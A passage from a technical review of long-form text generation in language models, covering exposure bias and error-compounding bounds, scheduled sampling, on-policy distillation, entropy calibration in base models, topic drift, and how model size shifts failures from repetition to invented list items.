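The choice of expert and of divergence may account for the rest. He and colleagues used an artificial writer as the expert, so they knew its true probabilities exactly, while Arora and colleagues relied on an approximation. He and colleagues also used divergences that have an upper limit at each token. The KL divergence used by Arora and colleagues has no such limit, so a few tokens to which GPT-2 gave almost no probability could dominate the total. Neither group ran the other's measure on its own models. Exposure bias is probably small over a paragraph and measurable over a page,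 but these experiments don't show how large it is over 5,000 tokens.

Later researchers have reused the idea for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The teacher can serve as the expert, so no stand-in is needed. *DistillLens* (2026) adopts Arora and colleagues' measure. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) studies a student that handles both images and text, and finds that the gap between its total error on its own prefixes and on reference prefixes widens with length. This is weak evidence of compounding, because the gap would also widen if the student did worse on its own prefixes by the same small amount at every step. Rising entropy within a rollout is another possible sign of accumulated error, and measuring it requires no expert.

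### When length matters in theory

The quadratic bound describes a learner about which we know only the error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked what happens if the learner minimises log loss, as language models do. Adding the log loss over all the tokens of a document gives the negative log probability of the whole document, so training on single tokens also fits the distribution of whole texts. Suppose that one of $|\Pi|$ candidate models matches the true distribution exactly. After training on $n$ documents, the chosen model satisfies, with probability $1-\delta$,

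$$D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $D$ is the Hellinger distance between the model's texts and the true ones. The average of any score from 0 to 1 given to whole texts can differ between the two by at most $D$. If the logarithm is 1,000 and there are a million documents, that is at most 0.045, for texts of 100 tokens or 10,000.

The reason is clearest when the expert always makes the same decision in the same situation. The model and the expert then produce the same sequence until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at least once is the same whether we follow the expert's sequence or the model's. A model that rarely disagrees with the expert anywhere in a document therefore has few chances to compound an error.

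This is compatible with the bound of Braverman and colleagues, which grows with length if the excess loss per token stays fixed. Foster and colleagues' result implies that the excess per token can shrink as training documents get longer, because longer documents contain more evidence about the same model. This requires the model to use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. Length matters again if each step has separate parameters, or if the score adds up over tokens, since even a constant share of bad tokens means more of them in a longer text.

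Foster and colleagues trained programs to imitate experts in a walking simulation and an Atari game, and the programs did not perform worse on longer runs. In simplified tests on language, performance was largely independent of length, though they call those results more nuanced.

The formula's bound is too loose to rule anything out for an actual base model. GPT-2 Large has 762 million parameters, and if each takes up 16 bits, the logarithm of the number of possible models is about 8 billion, far more than the number of documents in 40 gigabytes of text. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes some candidate model matches human writing exactly. The softmax bottleneck that Finlayson and colleagues describe is one reason to doubt that assumption.

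Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when no candidate is exact. Length then matters again, because log loss can choose the wrong candidate. Suppose that training has to choose between two models:

- Model A is perfect except on 1 document in 1,000, where it loses an extra 2 bits per token.
- Model B loses an extra 0.001 bits per token on every document.

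Model A's average excess is 0.002 bits per token, higher than B's, so training favors B. But the text A generates is practically indistinguishable from human text at any length, while B's small errors add up. If B's errors are spread evenly, an ideal judge shown a single text could correctly tell whether B or a person wrote it about 60 per cent of the time at 200 tokens and 80 per cent at 2,000.

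Rohatgi and colleagues compare the squared distance $D^2$ of the chosen model with that of the best candidate. For any training loss that adds up a term for each token, the ratio grows at least in proportion to length in the worst case. The same lower bound applies to the losses in online methods such as DAgger. Ordinary log loss can do worse, but they give a modified version that comes close to the bound. A different kind of estimator keeps the ratio constant, so the training data contains enough information to avoid the problem. But it is impractical to compute, and for a simplified class of models they prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do much better than proportional growth. These proofs show that errors can compound in an imperfect model, but not how close transformers trained on human text come to the worst case.

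### Scheduled sampling and Huszár's objection

Bengio and colleagues' remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes the model's own tokens into its training text. At each position, the program randomly keeps the human token in the prefix or replaces it with one drawn from the model, but the model must still predict the next token of the human original. The probability of replacement starts at zero and gradually rises during training. The method contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition.

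Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proves that this teaches the model the wrong distribution, however much data it has. Suppose that half of all texts read "hot soup" and half "cold beer". The program may replace "cold" in "cold beer" with the model's own "hot", then train the model to continue with "beer". If the program always replaces the first word, the model learns to ignore that word, and half of its texts come out as "hot beer" or "cold soup". If the program replaces the word half the time, a quarter of the model's texts still have the wrong ending. Such a model may recover easily from mistakes, but only because it relies less on what it has written. Huszár suspects that the captioning system did well because its developers stopped training before the method took full effect.

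DAgger avoids the fault because the expert sees the altered situation and responds to it. MIXER, a method from Ranzato and colleagues, avoids it by having the model write text itself and rewarding the model for the text's quality, as measured by a score such as BLEU. The model then trains under the conditions in which it will generate, but it learns to improve only what the score measures.

Reducing exposure bias doesn't guarantee better text. Tianxing He and colleagues also tested ScratchGAN, a model that is trained on its own samples to fool a classifier that tries to detect them. By their distance measure, it mostly did better with its own prefixes than with human ones. Yet its developers acknowledge that its text was worse than an ordinary model's.

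### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea with a teacher model in place of the human expert. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the method back to Ross and colleagues and describes the procedure. The student writes a continuation, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position, and the student adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's. In the older, off-policy form, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. For this form, *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case error that again grows with the square of the text's length.

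A common objective, which *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out, is the reverse KL divergence. If the student gives a text $x$ the probability $q(x)$ and the teacher gives it $p(x)$, the student minimises

$$\sum_{x}q(x)\,\bigl(\log q(x)-\log p(x)\bigr).$$

Training in this reverse direction weights each text by how often the student writes it, so the penalty is large for writing text that is improbable under the teacher and small for leaving out text the teacher would write. If a teacher uses three endings equally often and the student writes only one of them, the penalty is 1.58 bits for the whole text. Under ordinary log loss, the penalty for such omissions has no upper limit. Huszár argued in 2015 that reverse training is suited to generating natural-looking samples, and that ordinary training leads models to produce things nobody would write. But reverse training introduces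 a different failure to match the teacher, because the student may lose much of the teacher's range even when each passage looks right.

Generating on-policy text during training takes a lot of compute, and researchers disagree about its benefit. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to reduce exposure bias without sampling from the student. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), well-tuned off-policy methods recover the skills of several teachers about as well as an on-policy method does. This result is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theory, in which learning from corrections to the model's own output has no general advantage over learning from the expert's text with log loss if some candidate model matches the expert exactly. On-policy training should help most when the student is too small to represent its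 teacher, but Rohatgi and colleagues' lower bound implies that even then it may not remove the dependence of error on length.

A suitable teacher for a base model is hard to find, because no existing model gives the true human distribution after a flawed prefix. A larger base model can pass on its own probabilities, but these include its errors. A post-trained teacher may be better at recovering from mistakes, which an agent needs to do when it works from a history of its own failed actions. But a student that copies such a teacher learns to continue text as the teacher would, rather than as people do.

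## Rising entropy in long samples from base models

To measure how errors build up, Arora and colleagues needed a stand-in for a human expert. Comparing entropy with log loss is simpler because it requires only the model and some human text.

### Entropy calibration

A model is entropy calibrated if its average entropy per step when generating text equals its average log loss per token on human text. Cao and colleagues derive this condition from the ordinary calibration of classifiers. A classifier with 80 per cent confidence should be right 80 per cent of the time, and a language model with 3 bits of entropy per step should have a log loss of 3 bits per token on human text. The calibration error is the entropy minus the log loss, so a positive error means the model is underconfident.

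The condition compares only averages, so opposite faults can cancel out. A model that repeats itself after half its prompts and writes nonsense after the other half could have a calibration error of zero. Plotting entropy at each step shows whether the error grows with length.

### The first measurements

In 2019, Braverman and colleagues measured the entropy of four models by pure sampling. They started each rollout from human text and averaged over more than 500 rollouts. Two of the models were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The table gives log loss and entropy as effective numbers of choices per word:

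| Model | Training text | Human text | Rollouts, step 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2's entropy reached 5.9 bits, compared with a log loss of 4.6 bits on human text. The researchers plotted each model's entropy against a single average of its log loss, so they didn't show that log loss stays flat as a document goes on. Cao and colleagues later provided evidence that it does. GPT-2's average log loss came from only a few New York Times articles, because OpenAI had not published its validation data.

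The bound that Braverman and colleagues proved for this gap again depends on ε, the excess log loss per token in natural-logarithm units. Write M for the size of the vocabulary and T for the length of the text. After a tiny adjustment that gives every possible text some probability, the gap per token is at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right).$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 and an ε of only 0.0001, the bound is 2.2 bits at 100 tokens and 7.0 bits at 1,000. GPT-2's gap of 1.4 bits is below both values, so the bound is consistent with the observed rise but doesn't determine its size.

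An example from the same paper shows how a gap this large could arise. Suppose a model writes perfectly, except that at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. Its log loss is only about 0.0014 bits per token higher than a perfect model's, but by token 1,000, 63 per cent of its rollouts have switched to random words.

### Repetition at low entropy and incoherence at high entropy

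In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) showed what text looks like at different levels of entropy. They prompted the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) with a passage about Claude Shannon meeting Alan Turing in 1943 and generated 200-token continuations. For each text, they computed the average surprise, or the average negative log probability of its tokens. Under pure sampling, this equals the model's entropy on average.

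| Source | Average surprise (bits) | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.4 | 1.5 | The same sentence about a German cipher until the text ends |
| Top-p, p = 0.4, another sample | 1.9 | Shannon visits Moscow to meet the head of the NSA, then a sentence about the FBI recurs |
| Human | 5.3 | Shannon and Turing meet at teatime, then an account of Shannon's later work |
| Pure sampling | 6.3 | Invented publishers, a police verdict and "Jim Gilmore and its wife" |

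Basu and colleagues used the same model and opening to generate ten 900-token samples at each setting of top-k and top-p sampling. With small values of k or p, which exclude more of the possible next tokens, average surprise fell as the text went on and repetition increased. They call this the boredom trap. With large values, surprise rose and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. At settings in between, surprise levelled off, as it did in the one human continuation they measured.

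In 200-token samples, the share of repeated tokens fell almost linearly as surprise rose. The relationship was nearly the same for top-k, top-p and different temperatures. Repetition of long phrases almost vanished above 3 bits of surprise. These results don't establish whether low surprise causes repetition or the reverse, because a loop itself makes the next token easy to predict.

Basu and colleagues' decoding rule, Mirostat, compares the surprise of each new token with a target, then lengthens the top-k list if the text is too predictable or shortens it if the text is too surprising. This held surprise steady through 900 tokens. But a sample with a target of 1.8 bits still repeated a long clause, so holding surprise steady at a low level doesn't prevent repetition.

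The researchers also asked 43 people to rate 300-token texts with an average surprise of 2.5, 3, 4 or 5 bits. The texts at 3 bits got the best ratings, and more than half the raters thought a human had written them. Mirostat and top-p got similar ratings at the same level of surprise. The raters preferred generated text that was much more predictable to GPT-2 than the human passage in the table, which had a surprise of 5.3 bits. Tuning entropy for readability can therefore take a rollout further from the human distribution.

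Low entropy can also come from memorised text. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts generated by Qwen2.5 14B, a much larger base model, by entropy. One of the lowest, at about 0.1 bits, was an encyclopedia entry on an episode of *The Office*. They describe such excerpts as either repetitive or copied from the training data. Excerpts at about 3.7 bits read well. The highest, at 7 to 11 bits, included broken web code and a recipe that broke down into disconnected phrases. MAUVE scores, which measure similarity to human text, fell at both extremes.

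### Entropy in larger models

Cao and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on 19 base models from four families: Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). They used Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and solutions to programming contests. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text, along with the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and then wrote up to 1,024 tokens by pure sampling. They used 5,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset.

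In every model family and on every dataset, log loss stayed roughly level while entropy rose above it, and the gap grew with the number of steps. Entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones on articles and stories, but more slowly in larger models on code.

The researchers generated text with the full models but scored it with versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They scored the human texts the same way, which limits the compression's effect on the comparison, though it could still shift the gap a little.

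A more important limit is length. A text of 1,024 tokens is under 800 words, while Roig tested models on prompts nearly 200 times as long. The results don't show whether entropy keeps rising beyond that point, levels off, or falls as rollouts get caught in loops. According to *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), whether longer outputs stay informative or become redundant is poorly understood. The paper proposes measuring the correlation between an output's length and its entropy per token for each prompt.

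### How rare tokens could derail a rollout

Cao and colleagues explain the rise in entropy through rare tokens. As in Hewitt and colleagues' account of smoothing, a model that samples a rare token has to continue from an unfamiliar context, and its later predictions become less certain. Cao and colleagues also predict how the problem should change as the training data grows.

The prediction comes from a simplified model:

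1. The training data contains m tokens drawn independently of one another. The i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i<sup>α</sup>. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more of the probability on rare tokens.
2. The model writes by drawing tokens at random from its training data.
3. If it draws a token that occurred only once in training, it derails permanently, and its entropy at every later step is higher by a fixed amount C.

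Let q be the chance of drawing such a token at each step. By step t, the chance that the rollout has derailed is about qt, as long as that number is small. If $H_0$ is the normal entropy, the average entropy is therefore

$$H_t\approx H_0+q\,t\,C.$$

If q is 1 in 5,000 and C is 3 bits, entropy is about 0.6 bits too high after 1,000 tokens. The total excess over a text of length L is about $qCL^2/2$, which grows with the square of the length, as in the worst case for imitation learning.

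More training data helps only if it reduces q. Since the model draws tokens as often as they occurred in training, q is the share of the training data made up of tokens that occurred exactly once. A token is likely to occur about once if its probability is near 1/m. Because probability falls as 1/i<sup>α</sup>, tokens reach this level at a rank proportional to $m^{1/\alpha}$. The number of tokens around that rank grows at the same rate. Dividing by the m tokens in the training data gives

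$$q\propto m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

Ten times as much data reduces q by 54 per cent if α is 1.5, but by only 19 per cent if α is 1.1. As α approaches 1, the benefit disappears, because more data introduces new rare tokens almost as fast as it makes the old ones common. Cao and colleagues suggest that ideas in text follow a similar pattern, so some subjects would always appear only once in a larger model's training data.

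They measured α at 0.92 for the Wikipedia articles, 1.11 for the stories and 1.5 for the code. The formula then gives exponents of 0.09, −0.10 and −0.33. Strictly, the formula only applies when α is above 1, because otherwise the probabilities over an unlimited vocabulary can't add up to 1. So the Wikipedia exponent is best read as a prediction of almost no improvement.

The assumption that derailment is permanent is doubtful, because He et al. found that their model recovered its fluency even after scrambled prefixes. If rollouts recover, entropy should eventually level off, although a smaller q would still lower that level. Cao et al. tested the exponents that the account predicts, but they didn't check whether entropy jumps after rare tokens in actual rollouts.

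### Improvement with scale

To test the prediction, Cao and colleagues plotted the calibration error of each base model against its number of parameters, using logarithmic scales for both. The slope of the fitted line is the scaling exponent. If training data grows in proportion to the model, the theory predicts the same exponent for both. The last two columns below follow from the exponents by arithmetic:

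| Families | Text | Exponent (approximate) | Growth needed to halve the error | Growth needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Pythia | Prose | 0 | No amount | No amount |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Prose | −0.13 | 200 times | 50 million times |
| Llama 2, Pythia | Code | −0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Code | −0.35 | 7 times | 700 times |

If the exponent is −0.10, as predicted for stories, cutting the error to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much data. People have not written that much text, even if developers could afford to train on it.

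Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models accumulate error at about the same rate as smaller ones. That describes the older families well, but in the newer ones error falls somewhat as models get larger. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, and an exponent of −0.13 implies that this nearly halves the error. The researchers speculate that developers of the newer models add a late stage of training on cleaner and less varied text. They can't check this because only Pythia, of the four families, has public training details.

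The match between theory and measurement is also based on only three datasets. Code differs from prose in other ways besides its distribution of tokens. For example, programming languages have strict grammar, and contest solutions have a fixed goal. Any of these differences might help larger models stay coherent.

For prose, though, these results favour the critics of the simulator picture. Models that predict human text better have so far produced long samples that match it only slightly more closely.

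### Lower temperature and instruction tuning

Lowering the temperature reduces entropy, but it also makes the model worse at predicting human text. In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", if people choose the next word exactly as often as the model predicts, a temperature of 0.5 lowers entropy from 1.75 to 1.35 bits. Log loss rises from 1.75 to 1.91 bits, because people still write "your" and "that" as often as before.

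The same trade-off applies to an underconfident base model if its predictions are about right after human prefixes and too uncertain only after its own, because a lower temperature sharpens the predictions in both cases. Cao and colleagues compared temperatures of 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and found that each reduction lowered entropy and raised log loss. The temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar for models of different sizes.

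They treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, since a model can keep it low only by giving some probability to everything people write. A model with zero calibration error at a reduced temperature may therefore write stable text while missing part of the range of human writing.

Instruction tuning similarly lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text in Qwen2.5 and Llama 2. In Qwen2.5, both changes were greater in larger models, and the largest tuned models became overconfident. The effect of size varied across families. In Llama 3, instruction tuning appeared to increase the calibration error, but the researchers suspect a fault in how their software handled Llama 3's tokens.

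This comparison helps explain how chat assistants can write long, coherent answers even though their base models accumulate errors. Instruction tuning narrows the range of text the model is likely to write, so it has fewer chances to lose coherence. But developers chose their own training data and methods for each model family, so the comparison can't show which part of the tuning lowers entropy.

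### Calibration without the extra log loss

Braverman and colleagues proved that a model can, in principle, be calibrated without becoming worse at predicting human text. Their method applies temperature to the probability of a whole text instead of to each token. It is impossible to run exactly, because it requires a sum over every possible text. They also tested a shortcut that adjusts each word's probability according to the model's entropy one step later. In an LSTM, this cut the effective number of choices in long samples by almost 20.

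Cao and colleagues extend the idea to the rest of the text. Let $F(y_{\le t})$ be the total entropy the model would have over all remaining steps if it chose the token $y_t$. The adjusted model is

$$\tilde p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\propto\hat p(y_t\mid y_{<t})^{1+\alpha_t}\,e^{-\alpha_tF(y_{\le t})}.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets the strength of the adjustment at step t and is unrelated to the α that describes rare tokens. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.1 and one token leads to 20 nats more future entropy than another, the second factor divides its probability relative to the other's by 7.4. A rare surname that the model can handle keeps most of its probability, whereas ordinary truncation might remove it.

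The procedure chooses each $\alpha_t$ by minimising log loss on human text, starting from the last step and working backwards. Setting $\alpha_t$ to zero makes no adjustment at that step, so the best choice cannot increase log loss. At the minimum, a small change in $\alpha_t$ no longer affects log loss. Cao and colleagues show that this condition makes entropy match log loss to within a calibration error per token of at most about twice the average error in predicting F, plus a small term for inexact minimisation.

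The theorem assumes that someone can train accurate predictors of future entropy. The procedure needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions, that is about 51 million predictors, each trained on data from repeated sampling. The result therefore shows that the trade-off is avoidable in theory but doesn't give developers a usable decoding rule.

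### Topic drift

Rising entropy is not a reliable sign of topic drift. One sample from Braverman and colleagues reads like a press release throughout, but its subject changes from a games company called Bluepoint to BlueKai, then BluetoothQ Interactive, and finally BlueMountain. They chose openings that had led to unusually long rollouts, so we can't use this example of drift to estimate how common it is.

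They also estimated how much a model uses distant words. For an LSTM trained on Penn Treebank, words more than five places back reduced uncertainty about the next word by at most 0.89 bits, and words more than 30 places back reduced it by at most 0.31 bits. If distant words have so little influence, a model can stay on its subject only if the subject is restated often. These figures may not apply to transformers, which can attend directly to any token in their window.

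Other measures look inside the network while it writes. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use two that relate the current token to the prompt:

- Attention to the prompt is the share of attention in the last layer that goes from the newest token to the opening tokens of the prompt, averaged over the attention heads.
- Distance from the prompt is the distance between the network's internal numbers for the newest token and those for the last token of the prompt.

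They combine these with a measure of whether entropy has left a normal range, and call the result the Fatigue Index. Their main test used 27,405 outputs from OPT 2.7B, a base model, on three sets of questions. The index rose sharply over the first five tokens and then more slowly. Its correlation with the share of repeated text in the whole output was 0.82 to 0.86, but only 0.38 to 0.43 when they used just the first 20 tokens.

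The researchers tested how well the index and its individual signals identified the most repetitive quarter of the answers on one dataset. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the index scored about 0.98, entropy alone about 0.95 and distance alone at least 0.93. Loss of attention to the prompt scored 0.31, which suggests that the model paid more attention to the prompt when it produced the most repetitive answers. The index still gives this signal the most weight, because the researchers expect it to reflect how well a model follows instructions.

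These results support the index as a detector of repetition, which is all that Marwah and colleagues claim to have validated. The results don't show that it detects topic drift, because the outputs were at most 120 tokens long and a loop can repeat a sentence that is on topic. Distance from the prompt also grew at similar rates in most of the nine models that Marwah and colleagues compared, which had 1 to 13 billion parameters. They conclude that larger models stay more coherent while moving just as far from the prompt, which means that distance alone is a poor measure of coherence.

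Both signals would also change in text that stays faithful to its prompt. Attention weights add up to 1, so if a model spread them evenly, a 50-token prompt would receive half of the total at token 100 and 5 per cent at token 1,000. A human memoir that starts with a lighthouse may reasonably end with a wedding. Both signals would therefore need a baseline from human texts.

Human judgement is a more direct measure. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether long rollouts kept to their subject by asking evaluators which of two endings belonged to a document. But the evaluators compared decoding rules with each other, so their choices don't show how much more rollouts drift than human documents do. Replacing one ending with the human original would test this. Readers could also mark each sentence that leaves the subject or contradicts an earlier one, which would show where the drift began.

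## Model size and training length in Pythia, OLMo and Llama

Cao and colleagues found that, in prose, larger Pythia and Llama 2 models build up excess entropy about as fast as smaller ones. Size more clearly affects what these models write when they run out of facts. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for lists longer than anyone could complete correctly. Small models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger models made up more new items.

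Ivgi and colleagues call these responses fallback behaviours and rank three of them from simplest to most complex. Sequence repetition is an exact copy of earlier text. Degenerate text is a variation on earlier text that adds nothing, such as the same fact in other words. Hallucinations are false statements that sound plausible. Copying is the simplest because the copied text already fits the context, whereas a convincing hallucination has to resemble a true answer.

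### The list test

A typical prompt reads "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings:", followed by a new line with "1." The rings have only five colours, so a model that continues to 25 must repeat or invent at least 20 items. The researchers scored each item as correct, repeated or invented, and counted later occurrences of an invented item as repeated.

| Set of prompts | Contents |
|---|---|
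| TriviaFacts | 95 list questions on well-known facts, with at most 15 correct answers each |
| Qampari | 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia |
| FakeQampari | Qampari questions with made-up names, so that no answer is correct |
| BioGeneration | Openings of 125 biographies, 25 at each of five levels of fame |

The main comparison used the eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same data in the same way, so differences between them are mostly due to size. The other base models were OLMo (1 and 7 billion), from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). The researchers excluded the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 because its output was so poor that they suspected a fault in the released file.

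*From Loops to Oops* studied training length using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Its code repository lists checkpoints of OLMo 7B, for example, from 4 billion to 2.5 trillion training tokens. Decoding was greedy unless stated otherwise.

### Two continuations of one list

The following continuations of the Olympic prompt are invented, but they follow the pattern that Ivgi and colleagues report for small and large models:

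| Items | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Blue, red, green, blue, red | Blue, yellow, black, green, red |
| 6–12 | Green, blue, red, green, blue, red, green | White, orange, purple, gold, silver, pink, brown |
| 13–25 | The same three colours in turn | White, orange, purple and so on again |
| Score | 3 correct, 0 invented, 22 repeated | 5 correct, 7 invented, 13 repeated |

After each number, the model has to supply another colour. In the small model, a colour already on the list becomes the most probable choice after only three items, so the model never lists yellow or black. In the large model, unused colours are still more probable at that point, so it adds yellow and black, which are correct, but then white and orange, which are not. Eventually the large model starts to repeat itself too.

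### More parameters, more training and instruction tuning

Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, more invented ones and fewer repeats, on both TriviaFacts and Qampari. The same trend appeared in OLMo and Llama 2.

The questions about fictitious people have no correct answers. One prompt asks for 25 manga by a nonexistent artist, Haru Tanemura. Invented items made up about 15 per cent of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30 per cent from larger ones. The larger models repeated themselves less, and no model declined to answer.

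Invented titles are false, but a list of plausible ones may resemble a human-written list more closely than one title repeated 25 times. A person who published a list headed "25 manga by Haru Tanemura" would include 25 different titles, whether or not they were real.

Training a model for longer had a similar effect to making it larger. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia 6.9B mainly repeated itself. Later checkpoints gave more correct answers, more invented ones and fewer repeats. Pythia 12B and both sizes of OLMo changed in the same way.

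Instruction tuning also reduced repetition and increased invention. The change was much larger in OLMo and Llama 2 than in Dolly, a lightly tuned version of Pythia. The tuned models were more likely to end the text early.

This trade between repetition and invention is partly due to the prompt, which asks for 25 items. A model that runs out of facts to recall must either repeat or invent items to complete the list. Ivgi and colleagues therefore ran TriviaFacts again without the number 25 in the prompt, and larger models still invented more.

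The biographies also have no set length. The researchers sampled them from several Pythia sizes at a temperature of 0.5, split each one into single claims and had ChatGPT 3.5 check the claims against Wikipedia. For the least-known people, larger models made more claims, and a larger share of those claims was false. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the lists, because the automatic check misses some claims and mislabels others. Sewon Min and colleagues, who developed the check, had found that larger models within a family generally get a smaller share of their claims wrong.

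### The order within a single text

The three behaviours also appear within single texts, in the reverse order. When asked for 25 planets, one model listed all eight correctly, then wrongly added Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, all of which astronomers once classed as planets. The remaining 12 items repeated the last four of these names.

Ivgi and colleagues report that Pythia 12B nearly always gave its correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. To test this order, they labeled each item as correct, invented or repeated, and measured how often the next item's label was the same or came later in the order. All 24 steps in the planet list fit, for a score of 1. The same 25 labels in random order would score 0.67 on average. Across 14 models and three combinations of questions and decoding, the real order scored higher than random orders, with p-values below 10<sup>−8</sup>.

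Random order is too easy a comparison, however, because an item can only be a repeat if it has appeared before. If a model picked every item at random from the same 13 names, the first item could never be a repeat, the sixth would be one 33 per cent of the time, and the twentieth 78 per cent. Repeats would become more common later in the list even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. The finding that correct answers come before invented ones is more informative, because the scoring doesn't force that order.

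Some lists do not follow even this order. One model's list of halogens, a group of chemical elements, began with caesium and neon, which are not halogens, before reaching fluorine.

In prose, the change is more gradual. Llama 3 8B's biography of the actress Elsa Pataky began with facts about her films, then invented two brothers for her, restated her film roles in slightly different words, and finally repeated whole sentences. To measure this repetition, the researchers divided the number of different tokens in a text by its length. Wikipedia biographies almost always stayed above 0.6 for up to 512 tokens. The weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, so more than half of their tokens were repeats. Llama 3 8B had a slightly higher ratio, but it also declined towards zero as the text grew.

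This comparison with human text matters because any long text reuses common words. But the researchers used a temperature of 0.5 for their biographies, and a temperature that low makes repetition more likely by itself, as Farid's tests on GPT-2 showed.

### Sampling and other ways out of the list

Ivgi and colleagues generated five answers per TriviaFacts question with Pythia 12B at each of several temperatures. Higher temperatures produced lists with fewer repeats and more inventions, but also fewer correct answers. The researchers suggest that random sampling skips facts to which the model gives only a modest probability. Raising p in top-p sampling also replaced repeats with inventions. Readers may find a false item in a varied list harder to notice than a loop.

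A base model could avoid both failures by moving on to another subject when it runs out of facts. Ivgi and colleagues don't give an overall rate for this, but they report that larger models rarely moved on, even when the prompt didn't specify a number of items. When models did move on, they usually repeated the earlier content, added material such as references, or wrote another list or biography in the same format.

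Some continuations turned into a different kind of document. One model listed 25 phases of human sleep by repeating the same five, then wrote what looks like a reply on a programming forum, including Java code for storing a list. The halogen list ended with instructions for downloading a program about the periodic table. Numbered lists are common on programming sites, so such a change may be faithful to the training data.

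The researchers also put three short, correct lists before the prompt, each followed by a new list, to show the models when to move on. Pythia and OLMo then moved on to a new list only slightly more often. Llama 2 did so often and Llama 3 even more often, although their share of inventions still rose with size. Pythia 410M's apparent successes were usually lists of about five items repeated indefinitely, so a count of new lists can include long loops.

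### Later evidence on size

Ivgi and colleagues presented their work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and the newest model family they tested was Llama 3. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the list test on newer open base models.

In the closest later test, Mahaut and Franzon prompted models with openings from the Pile. The smallest Pythia model produced much shorter loops than the larger ones, whose loops averaged about 25 tokens. Mahaut and Franzon say their figures confirm the earlier finding that small models repeat more, but the figures show no improvement above 1.4 billion parameters. Li and colleagues saw a similar levelling off in OPT. Size may help more with lists, where a larger model has learned more items that could come next, than with openings from ordinary documents.

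*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) also finds that, among models trained to reason at length before answering, the larger ones in each family loop less often under greedy decoding.

### Why entropy can rise while loops become rarer

Greedy decoding depends only on which token is the most probable, whereas entropy depends on the whole distribution. A small change at the top can therefore end a loop without changing entropy at all. Suppose two models have reached the sixth item of the Olympic list, with these probabilities for the next word:

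| Next word | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (already listed) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| White (new but false) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 50 other words, 0.01 each | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under greedy decoding, the small model repeats "blue" and the large one produces a new word, "white". Yet both distributions have an entropy of about 4.3 bits, because they contain the same probabilities assigned to different words. Under pure sampling, both models pick one of the other 50 words half the time. If some of those words lead to text that the models continue badly, both will go wrong equally often.

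Loops lower a text's entropy, so removing them can't correct entropy that is already too high. Pure sampling from GPT-2 also produced few loops to remove.

The two tasks also differ. A larger model knows more colours, planets and manga titles, so it takes longer to run out of list items. A prose continuation has no fixed set of answers to use up. According to Cao and colleagues, rare tokens derail it, and larger training sets do little to prevent this.

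Decoding alone doesn't account for the difference, because Ivgi and colleagues found the same effect of model size on lists at a temperature of 0.5, though that is still well below the temperature of 1 in pure sampling. To separate the effect of decoding from that of text type, researchers would have to run both kinds of prompt under both decoding rules and measure loops and entropy each time.

Such a test could also show whether models are uncertain when they fall back on repetition, as Ivgi and colleagues assume. They created uncertainty by asking for facts that don't exist, but they didn't measure it at each step. They allow that a model may be uncertain internally and still give the repeated token a very high probability. If so, low entropy at the start of a loop wouldn't count against their explanation, and researchers would need evidence from inside the network to test it. They could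 start with the repository, which includes the generated texts and a program that records the five most probable tokens at every step.

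## What instruction tuning and reasoning training change

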